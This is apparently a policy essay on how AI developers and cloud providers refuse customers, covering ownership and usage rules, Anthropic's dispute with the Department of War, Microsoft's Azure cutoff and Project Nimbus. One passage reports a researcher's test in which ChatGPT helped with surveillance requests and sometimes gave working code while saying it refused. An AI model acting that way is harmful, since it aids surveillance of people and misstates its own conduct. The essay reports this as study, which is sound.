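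US cash reporting rules are a good model for handling split transactions. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a sum to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. A developer's terms could likewise allow it to close all of a customer's accounts if the customer divides use between them to stay under a limit. The developer would then need to prove only the splitting, which its billing records may show, and not the purpose of the use.

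A barred company that can't import advanced chips might instead rent time on them in another country's data centre. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that covers certain foreign data-centre activities of this kind, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

No enforcement record shows how often customers use each method, but some methods cost far more than others. Selling a division or buying a payroll company takes months and costs millions, and few companies would do it to keep one AI model when they could switch to another. Relabelling revenue or opening a second account costs almost nothing. This suggests that a developer with a limited audit budget should spend most of it on definitions, accounts and linked customers, and examine mergers and share transfers closely only for its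 largest contracts.

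## Company practice: what AI developers refuse now

AI developers already refuse some customers, mostly without using a percentage threshold. They base these decisions on a customer's location, ownership, identity or intended use of the model.

| What the developer looks at | Example | What its staff need to know | Number in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their models only in listed countries | Where the customer is | None |
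| Ownership | Anthropic refuses companies that Chinese companies own | Who holds the shares, and through whom | More than 50 per cent |
| Use | Anthropic forbids mass surveillance of Americans | What the customer does with the model | None |
| Identity | Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to chosen organisations | Whether the customer is on the list | None |

A developer can apply several of these to one customer. For example, Anthropic's data agreement for schools holds the customer to both a usage policy, which lists forbidden purposes, and a policy on which countries the company serves.

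Under an identity rule, a developer lists either the customers it refuses or the customers it accepts, and the second approach is much stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic began offering Mythos to partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and it later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. A developer with a list of accepted customers needs no threshold, because it refuses everyone else. It has to examine each organisation it accepts, which is feasible for a few hundred but not for a whole customer base.

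### Where the customer is

Country lists are easy to apply, since a payment card and an internet address usually show where a customer is. But customers can easily evade these lists. People in China can reach Claude and ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from another country, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

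A company can get around rules about location by registering a subsidiary abroad. A subsidiary that is located in Singapore and pays from a Singapore bank, for example, breaks no such rule. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries there that get US technology this way. Anthropic wrote its ownership rule to close this loophole.

### Who owns the customer

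Anthropic's September 2025 rule, which took effect immediately, bars organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control from" places where the company does not offer its products, wherever those organisations operate. This includes entities more than 50 per cent owned by companies headquartered in those places. Because the broader test is control, an organisation below that threshold could also be barred.

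Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first is that companies controlled by authoritarian states can face legal orders to share data or help intelligence services, and they find these hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their managers want. A subsidiary could therefore end up building tools for a hostile army. The second is that such companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

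Majority ownership fits the first reason well. If the worry is that a government can give orders to a subsidiary through its parent, what matters is whether the parent owns enough of the subsidiary to control it. The second reason has less to do with abuse. Anthropic wrote that these companies could use distillation to compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries, and Anthropic is one of those companies.

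The rule uses ownership as a proxy for the end user, meaning the state that might ultimately benefit, and does not consider what the customer does. A bakery chain in Singapore fails if a Chinese food group owns 60 per cent of its shares, while a seller of face-tracking software passes if its owners are pension funds in Ohio.

Anthropic's announcement leaves several points open. Suppose a Singapore software firm has these owners:

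- a telecoms group headquartered in Beijing, with 30 per cent
- an internet company headquartered in Shenzhen, with 15 per cent
- a private investor who lives in Shanghai, with 10 per cent
- the founder, who lives in Singapore, with 45 per cent.

The largest Chinese stake is 30 per cent. The two Chinese companies together hold 45 per cent, or 55 with the investor. The announcement does not settle whether to add the stakes of unrelated owners, as the US Treasury does under its 50 per cent rule. The announcement mentions only "companies", so the investor probably doesn't count towards the percentage, but might count towards control.

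A company below the 50 per cent ownership threshold can still be refused, because the broader test also applies. A company at 45 per cent can't tell from the announcement whether Anthropic will serve it, which makes the rule less predictable, and predictability is the usual reason for having a threshold. The broader test does, however, let Anthropic refuse a firm whose Chinese minority owner holds most of the votes. The announcement doesn't say how a customer can prove its ownership or appeal.

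The ban covers organisations that reach Claude through cloud services as well as direct customers, according to The Decoder. Enforcing it on cloud customers depends partly on the cloud companies' own checks.

### What the ownership rule cost

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". If that means $200m to $300m a year, it was 4 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Anthropic took in $17.0bn in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, so the original sum now looks small. But the refused customers would probably have spent more each year too, so the revenue lost today is likely to be well above the estimate.

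The executive also accepted that competitors would pick up some of the business. The Decoder called Anthropic the first major US AI company to make such a rule, but doubted the rule would have much effect in China while companies there had strong models of their own, such as Qwen and DeepSeek. As when a single bank refuses a customer, the rule probably does more to keep Anthropic out of certain customers' work than to stop that work.

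A customer can evade the ownership rule by lying about who it is. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The accounts had no declared shareholders whose stakes could be added up, so enforcing the rule depended on monitoring how they used the model, which is how Anthropic found them.

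### What the model may do

Developers address surveillance and weapons in their usage policies. These policies restrict what customers do with the model, regardless of how much of a customer's business the forbidden purpose makes up. A spyware company can use the model for payroll all year without breaking the policy, but a hospital breaks it by using the model even once to stalk a former employee.

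OpenAI has disclosed some cases in which it enforced its policy. In February 2025 it banned accounts it had traced to China that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and report them to Chinese authorities. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) recounts that the same people had also used ChatGPT to draft sales material for the tool and to analyse screenshots about Uyghur rights protests.

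A revenue threshold could not have identified these users, because people don't submit company figures when they open a chat account. A usage share would also have been hard to measure, because debugging looks much the same whatever the program is for. The sales material revealed the program's purpose by describing how its reports would reach Chinese embassies and intelligence agents.

Companies also refuse less than their written policies suggest when they rely on the model to do the refusing. Between March and May 2026, Hussain submitted 55 plainly worded requests for surveillance help through ChatGPT's public website, including one for the technical specification of a hidden audio network in an apartment. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55. It sometimes supplied working code or detailed instructions even when it said it was refusing.

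That 60 per cent doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because Hussain refined the requests through trials on ChatGPT itself and included some that could be ordinary technical tasks, such as building face recognition across several cameras. The test also didn't cover what OpenAI does about an account afterwards. But it shows that a developer can't count on the model to apply a ban on surveillance, partly because so many of the component tasks have innocent uses.

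### Google's list and its removal

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used object recognition to speed up the analysis of drone images. Google's employees protested, and its contract ended in 2019, but the programme continued without it. In 2018, during the dispute, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

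Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. In its revised principles, Google instead promises human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

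In Kaplow's terms, Google replaced a rule with a standard. An employee who objects to a weapons project can no longer point to a line in a public document. They now have to argue that the project would break international law or lacks enough oversight, and managers who want the contract can dispute that. Google may still refuse some weapons work, but outsiders can no longer tell from its principles which projects it would refuse.

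In January 2024, OpenAI dropped a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept narrower bans, such as one on using its models to develop weapons.

### Anthropic's two limits

Among the companies that kept explicit limits on military work, Anthropic went furthest into it, and its limits led to a public fight. Most of the facts here come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's suit against the Department of Defense (which the US government has called the Department of War since September 2025).

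US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200m over two years. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

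The department's work is entirely military, so a threshold on military revenue would have excluded it at any percentage. Anthropic instead gave it more freedom than an ordinary business gets, but refused it two uses.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to include such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

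Anthropic had different reasons for its positions on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be legal and still be an abuse. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, given how grave a mistake would be. The weapons objection should therefore lapse once models are reliable enough, while the surveillance objection lasts until the law changes.

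Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors that had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over it. The department wanted agreement by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Congress created the supply chain risk label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, so the first threat implied that Claude endangered national security even though the second implied that it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

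### The case for "all lawful uses"

A respectable argument for the department's position is that elected officials and the courts decide what an army may do, and a software company's private policy shouldn't overrule them. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to keep control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. The institute is a think tank close to the Trump administration.

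Thayer's argument would be far stronger against a developer whose model had no substitute. If the government can easily buy elsewhere, a supplier that excludes two uses controls only its own product. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. By June 2026 the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), which suggests Anthropic's limits were never much of a veto.

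One complaint about Anthropic's conduct deserves more weight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, that was a bad design. A commander who knows a limit in advance can plan without the tool, but granting exceptions by phone involves a company executive in a decision that may last only minutes. A developer that wants exceptions should write them into the contract.

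Michael also argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, but the evidence contradicted him. Anthropic supplies a finished model that the department or its contractor runs. After that, Anthropic can't see the department's requests, alter the model or shut it down. The monitoring built into Claude Gov records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read.

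Inside a classified network, Anthropic could not watch for forbidden uses or cut off the customer, though it can do both where it runs the model itself. The district court described Anthropic's two limits as "purely contractual", so they depended on the customer's good faith. The limits were still worth having because officials who sign a contract usually try to follow it, but Anthropic would not have known if they had broken it.

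### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement included two of the company's principles: a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. He added that the department agreed with both principles and already reflected them in law and policy.

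On paper, both companies object to nearly the same things. They differ on what happens when a legal use seems to violate one of the principles. If the principles only restate existing law, a clause allowing all lawful uses gives the department everything it asked for. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law set none. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He wrote it on the day he lost a large customer to OpenAI, so his judgement deserves less weight, but he raised a fair question about the wording.

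### When the customer punishes the refusal

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth issued an order that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have barred Nvidia, which sells to the military, from supplying Anthropic with chips it can't do without, as Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out.

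The formal designation in early March was narrower. Anthropic read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and told customers that their other work was unaffected. Many customers acted before they knew whether it affected them. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among the agencies that dropped or suspended Claude within days.

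Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different statutes. The results so far conflict:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
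| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Government's appeal against the March order on hold | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memo, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. Officials also kept negotiating after the designation, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin added that the department was free to choose another vendor but was wrong to go further.

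The appeals judges deferred more to the government. They refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the September majority as finding "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk.

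Anthropic argues that this ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to take the case. Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

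The size of the damage is uncertain. Anthropic told the district court that if the full measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. It had strong reason to put the figure high. Its revenue kept growing fast, but the court had blocked the measures within a month, so the growth doesn't show that they would have been harmless. The government's behaviour was mixed, as the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos in April.

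Anthropic's ownership rule cost it perhaps a few hundred million dollars. The rule matched US policy towards China, and the US government did not retaliate. Anthropic's two limits on the US military put billions of dollars at risk. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the incentive is clear, because a developer can refuse its government's rivals at much lower cost than it can refuse its own government. That incentive will put pressure on any rule about abusive states when the home government or one of its allies buys surveillance tools.

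A percentage threshold would not have protected Anthropic, since Hegseth objected to any restriction beyond those in law. But setting its terms in advance did help the company in the district court. Its two limits had been in place for two years, during which the department cleared it for secret work and praised Claude. Judge Lin treated this as evidence that the limits alone had not caused the government's alarm. A company that first raised its objection during the negotiation could not have made that argument. The appeals judges, however, described Anthropic's refusal to change its terms as the impetus for the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

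### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't check a threshold set as a percentage of a developer's own revenue unless the developer publishes its revenue by category. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 is the obvious place to look for such figures. Press accounts of its finances break revenue down by type of charge, sales channel and largest customers, but don't separate out military or surveillance customers.

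The lawsuit has produced better clues about the military's share of revenue. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100m a year, well under 1 per cent of the $33.3bn Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. But the company's estimate of "multiple billions" lost, which includes contractors and other clients who might leave, would be at least 6 per cent of that sum. A developer that promised to keep military revenue under 5 per cent could meet or exceed that limit depending on which figure it used.

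Anthropic's prospectus gives more detail on the consequences of refusing. The company warns investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay or give up purchases or ask for extra contractual protection, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also tells them that it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. That should make an expensive refusal easier to defend if a shareholder sues, but it does not oblige the company to publish a list of refusals.

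Developers publish only scattered information about refusals. OpenAI's threat reports describe selected accounts it has banned and what they were doing. Anthropic's figure for the ownership rule is an estimate an executive gave a newspaper, with no count of the companies refused. Even NSO Group, whose customers are far more secret, has at times reported how many customers it investigated, how many it cut off, and how much revenue it lost. A frontier developer could publish the same numbers for each of its rules without naming customers.

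## Company practice: what compute providers can see and refuse

A compute provider is one step further from its customers' work than a frontier developer that runs its own model, because the provider supplies only the machines and the customer decides what runs on them.

### What the provider learns

Suppose the software company that earns 15 per cent of its revenue from face tracking rents 500 AI chips for 90 days. To open an account, it gives the provider its legal name, address and payment details, which the provider can check against government registries and lists. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) treats these checks as feasible because banks already have people who do them. If the company rents through a reseller, though, the provider may know only the reseller, which signs the contract and pays the bill.

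The provider learns from the order which chips the company wants, how many, where and for how long. Before any work starts, and without looking at any code or data, it knows it is selling 1.08 million chip-hours in, say, Frankfurt.

Once the machines are running, the provider meters storage and traffic and can measure how hard the chips are working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains how it could use these readings to recognise when a customer is training a frontier model. The provider would list the few hardware set-ups suited to that job, record how known jobs behave on each, and compare the customer's readings with those records. Training tends to keep hundreds of linked chips busy for weeks, while the load from a model answering users rises and falls over the day. The comparison becomes less reliable if the customer disguises the work, and customers trying to avoid detection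 have good reason to do so.

Even a perfect classifier would identify only the kind of computation. A face-matching system that counts shoppers produces much the same readings as one that looks for dissidents. To tell them apart, the provider would have to look at the customer's data, which it normally doesn't do because privacy is part of what it sells. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from looking. Providers can ask customers to state the intended use, but they have little means of checking the answer.

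The provider's own engineers are sometimes a better source, because those who help a customer design its system may know exactly what it is for. The provider's head office learns this only if the engineers pass it on.

For a provider, then, the four percentages come out like this:

| Percentage | What the provider can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's revenue share | Ask, or estimate from published accounts | It sees what the customer spends, not what it earns |
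| Ownership share | Ask, then check company registers | Owners behind foreign holding companies |
| Usage share | Calculate total use, and sometimes estimate the part that serves the named purpose | It cannot see the purpose |
| Provider's own revenue share | Calculate, after sorting customers into categories | Customers who buy through resellers |

A compute provider can estimate how much of a customer's usage goes to a particular activity when the customer keeps separate accounts for separate teams. If the face-tracking team's account makes up $1.2m of a $2m bill, the estimate is 60 per cent. The true figure could be lower, because the team also stores unrelated files there, or higher, because another team does some of the face matching. The estimate also depends on the customer's willingness to keep the accounts separate.

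### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft employees raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of the company's Azure cloud in Gaza. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people there. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's Ministry of Defense did in clouds run by other companies.

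On 6 August the Guardian reported, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) describes leaked documents that put 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Azure servers in the Netherlands, though it is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft announced on 15 August that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate. On 25 September it disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit within Israel's defense ministry.

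Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had not accessed the content of Israel's Ministry of Defense at any point and had relied on its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. These records showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. This evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

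Journalists revealed the purpose, and Microsoft's billing records showed the quantities. Neither would have been enough alone. Microsoft presumably had the storage bills in May, but no reason to connect them with phone calls. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed employees disclosed the least. It also cites the Guardian's estimate that Microsoft gave Israeli military intelligence units 19,000 hours of engineering support, worth $10m, during the war.

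A provider knows exactly how much storage and engineering time each customer uses, so it could set absolute thresholds for asking questions. For example, once a known security agency exceeded 1,000 terabytes or 500 hours of tailored support, someone outside the local sales office would have to find out what the work was for. The local office is a poor judge of this. According to The Decoder, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its services. The subsidiary's head left in 2026, and Microsoft France temporarily took over its management.

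Microsoft cut off particular subscriptions but kept the ministry as a customer. It still provides the ministry with Office and Windows licences and helps defend its networks. A threshold based on a customer's overall business would have cut off the whole ministry, and would do the same to the US defence department. Microsoft also let the ministry try to show that its use of the disabled services was within the terms. This put the burden of proof on the customer, but only after an outside allegation and some supporting records.

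Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. If it did, the refusal ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but probably interrupted the surveillance only briefly.

In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised closer review of national security contracts before signing, further reviews when circumstances change, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. None of these steps includes a figure that would trigger a review. The digital rights group EFF and four other organisations, including Amnesty International, had asked Microsoft in May 2026 to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses.

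The Decoder's main criticism is that nobody looked at the stored data, so it remains unclear exactly what the unit kept there and how it used the recordings. This is a real gap, but the rule that kept investigators out of the ministry's files also keeps Microsoft out of a newspaper's or a hospital's. A provider that opened files whenever someone made an allegation would itself be a surveillance risk. Without opening any files, a provider can ask the customer to explain and suspend the service if it won't.

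### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon may have signed away the power that Microsoft used. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn contract to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military, for an initial seven years.

The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential report Google wrote three months before it won the Nimbus contract. Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software, and no right to restrict which services or information the government moved to the cloud. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept had reported in 2022 that Israeli state customers, including the defence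 ministry, could use Google's full set of AI tools.

Google estimated that its Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3bn between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and private companies. That averages $660m a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the 2024 revenue of its parent, Alphabet, which was $350bn. The contract would have fallen below any plausible limit on a customer's share of the provider's revenue. Google could not have calculated the military's share of usage either, because it had agreed not to see most of the information it would need.

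The reported limits on suspending service go further than the limits on what providers can see. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian that The Wire republished, draws on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaches their terms of service. A company that restricted use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. According to a second internal Google report, seen by The Intercept, Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

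Google maintains that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract, and that the work is not directed at sensitive or classified military workloads. It declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it cannot see customers' workloads. The Finance Ministry would not discuss the terms, but said that both companies had "stringent contractual obligations". The reported limits are probably close to the real ones, because the leaks come from both sides of the deal and agree with each other. A ministry lawyer also told reporters in 2021 that the tender did not allow the companies to end the service.

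Israel had an understandable reason for wanting conditions that limit a provider's right to suspend service. A state that moves its agencies' records to a foreign company's servers does not want employee protests in California to cut off its access. But a provider could guarantee service to civilian ministries and keep the right to suspend military and intelligence accounts. A provider that insists on a right to suspend may lose the sale to one that doesn't. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions.

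A percentage rule is useless to a provider, whatever the number, unless its contract lets it ask how the customer uses its compute and act on the answer. The provider has to obtain both rights before the customer moves in.

### Duties to know the customer

A legal duty would remove the disadvantage of being the only provider to ask questions. US sanctions already require providers to check customers' names. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed also requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal, and President Trump then revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

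The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates companies that develop, sell or use AI systems. It does not require cloud firms to find out who is renting their chips.

Researchers have mostly proposed checks on the largest users only. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt the training of dangerously powerful models, with know-your-customer checks on buyers of computing power among the tools. They use an absolute threshold as the trigger, and discuss 10<sup>25</sup> calculations for a single training run and a capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second for a cluster of chips. A cluster of that size running at full speed would finish such a run in about 28 hours.

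A provider can check this kind of threshold from the order form, so it is much easier to apply than a usage share. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed figure goes out of date as developers learn to build the same capability with fewer calculations. They suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, lowering it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing power than before. A customer could also split a run between two providers, and neither would see the total.

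A computing threshold is a poor way to detect surveillance because it is meant to detect the training of powerful models. Unit 8200 reportedly used Azure to store, transcribe and translate phone calls, which takes a great deal of storage but far less computing power than training a frontier model. A provider that checked only customers above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations would not have checked the unit.

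### Percentage limits on where chips may go

In January 2025 the US government wrote percentage limits for computing power into law. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The top tier, which could have bought chips freely, was the United States and 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. China, Russia and some 20 others were in the bottom tier, and every other country was in the middle.

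A company based in a top-tier country could apply for a trusted status and then build data centres in middle-tier countries, within limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in a supplement to the regulations:

| Maximum share of the company's AI computing power | Where | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | All countries outside the top tier together | Every company with this status |
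| 7 per cent | Any one country outside the top tier | Every company with this status |
| 50 per cent | Outside the United States | US companies only |

A US company with a million identical chips could therefore put 70,000 in Poland, 70,000 in India and 70,000 in Brazil. That would leave 40,000 for all other middle-tier countries, and at least 500,000 would have to stay in the United States.

The denominator was the combined processing power of the advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Counting the whole group prevented a company from changing its share by moving chips between subsidiaries, and measuring processing power prevented it from counting an old chip as equal to a new one. Companies would have reported their chips to BIS by facility every February and August, including any they had lost, broken or resold. A company can count its chips, and an inspector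 can check the count.

A limit on the share of a company's own capacity works differently from a limit on the share of its revenue. A company at the 7 per cent limit in Poland would have had to install more than 13 chips elsewhere for each one it added there. If a company with a million chips, 70,000 of them in Poland, scrapped 100,000 in the United States, its Polish share would rise to 7.8 per cent without the company adding any chips. The supplement doesn't address this case. The limit also allowed bigger companies to place more chips in Poland, so a company with 100,000 chips could place 7,000 there, while one with two million could place 140,000.

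Buyers without trusted status faced absolute caps instead. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these buyers could together buy about 50,000 advanced chips in each middle-tier country, or 100,000 if its government signed a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap. Trusted companies based in the middle tier could each get up to 320,000 chips over two years. BIS set the country cap at 790 million units of processing power, so buyers who chose a chip twice as fast would have reached it after 25,000 chips.

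None of these numbers depended on what the chips were for. A chip in Poland counted towards the 7 per cent whether it served a hospital or a secret police force, while a chip in Germany never counted. BIS regulated use separately, without a percentage. Trusted companies had to ensure that nobody used the chips for activities that enable human rights abuses, including "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", and to keep checking their end users. This would have amounted to a know-your-customer duty for the largest cloud firms. It is hard to see how they could have ruled out such uses by customers whose data they cannot read.

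BIS also set a much lower ownership threshold for disclosure than the 50 per cent it used for refusal. A trusted company had to report any stake held by owners from the bottom tier, unless the company was listed and the stake was under 1 per cent or $1m, whichever was lower. For a listed company worth $50bn, that limit was $1m, or 0.002 per cent. A developer could likewise require applicants to disclose small holdings by barred owners but refuse service only when the holdings are much larger.

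Critics objected mostly to the tiers. Only ten of the 27 EU members were in the top tier, so a data centre in Berlin was exempt and one in Warsaw was not, although both cities are in the EU's single market. Brad Smith of Microsoft argued in February 2025 that the limits would push middle-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft stood to lose sales, but its argument matches what happens when a few banks refuse a customer who can easily find another bank.

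The Trump administration agreed with the critics. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS began to rescind the rule, told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS argued that the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Nobody had to meet the limits, so there is no evidence of what they would have achieved. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US regulations, still showed the 50 per cent limit in August 2026.

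A narrower rule followed in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It moved exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review, if the exporter meets certain conditions. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies that want the chips in most other countries. One of the conditions is again a percentage limit, under which exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States. An exporter can calculate this limit from its own sales records, but if US sales of the chip fell by half, the permitted exports would too.

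## A worked test: candidate rules applied to real companies

Applying the candidate rules to eight real companies shows how differently the rules treat the same customers. The verdicts depend on the developer's aim, which here is only to keep its model from helping any government spy on people unlawfully. The test is only an illustration. The companies' requests are fictional, and some of the figures are assumptions because no public ones exist.

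### Eight companies and what they earn

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ranks the world's 100 largest arms producers each year and estimates how much of each company's revenue comes from arms. Four manufacturers in the test come from *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025). Lockheed Martin builds combat aircraft and missiles, and Rheinmetall makes armoured vehicles and ammunition. Honeywell and Thyssenkrupp are diversified groups that earn most of their revenue from civilian business.

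Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software, is harder to classify. Governments paid it $2.40bn in 2025, or 54 per cent of its revenue, and businesses paid $2.07bn, according to edgar.tools' *Segment and Geographic Information*, an extract from Palantir's accounts. SIPRI counts only military sales, and Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026) gives SIPRI's figure as $1.37bn, or about 31 per cent of revenue. The other $1bn or so of government revenue could come from a health ministry or a border police force, which the accounts put in the same segment.

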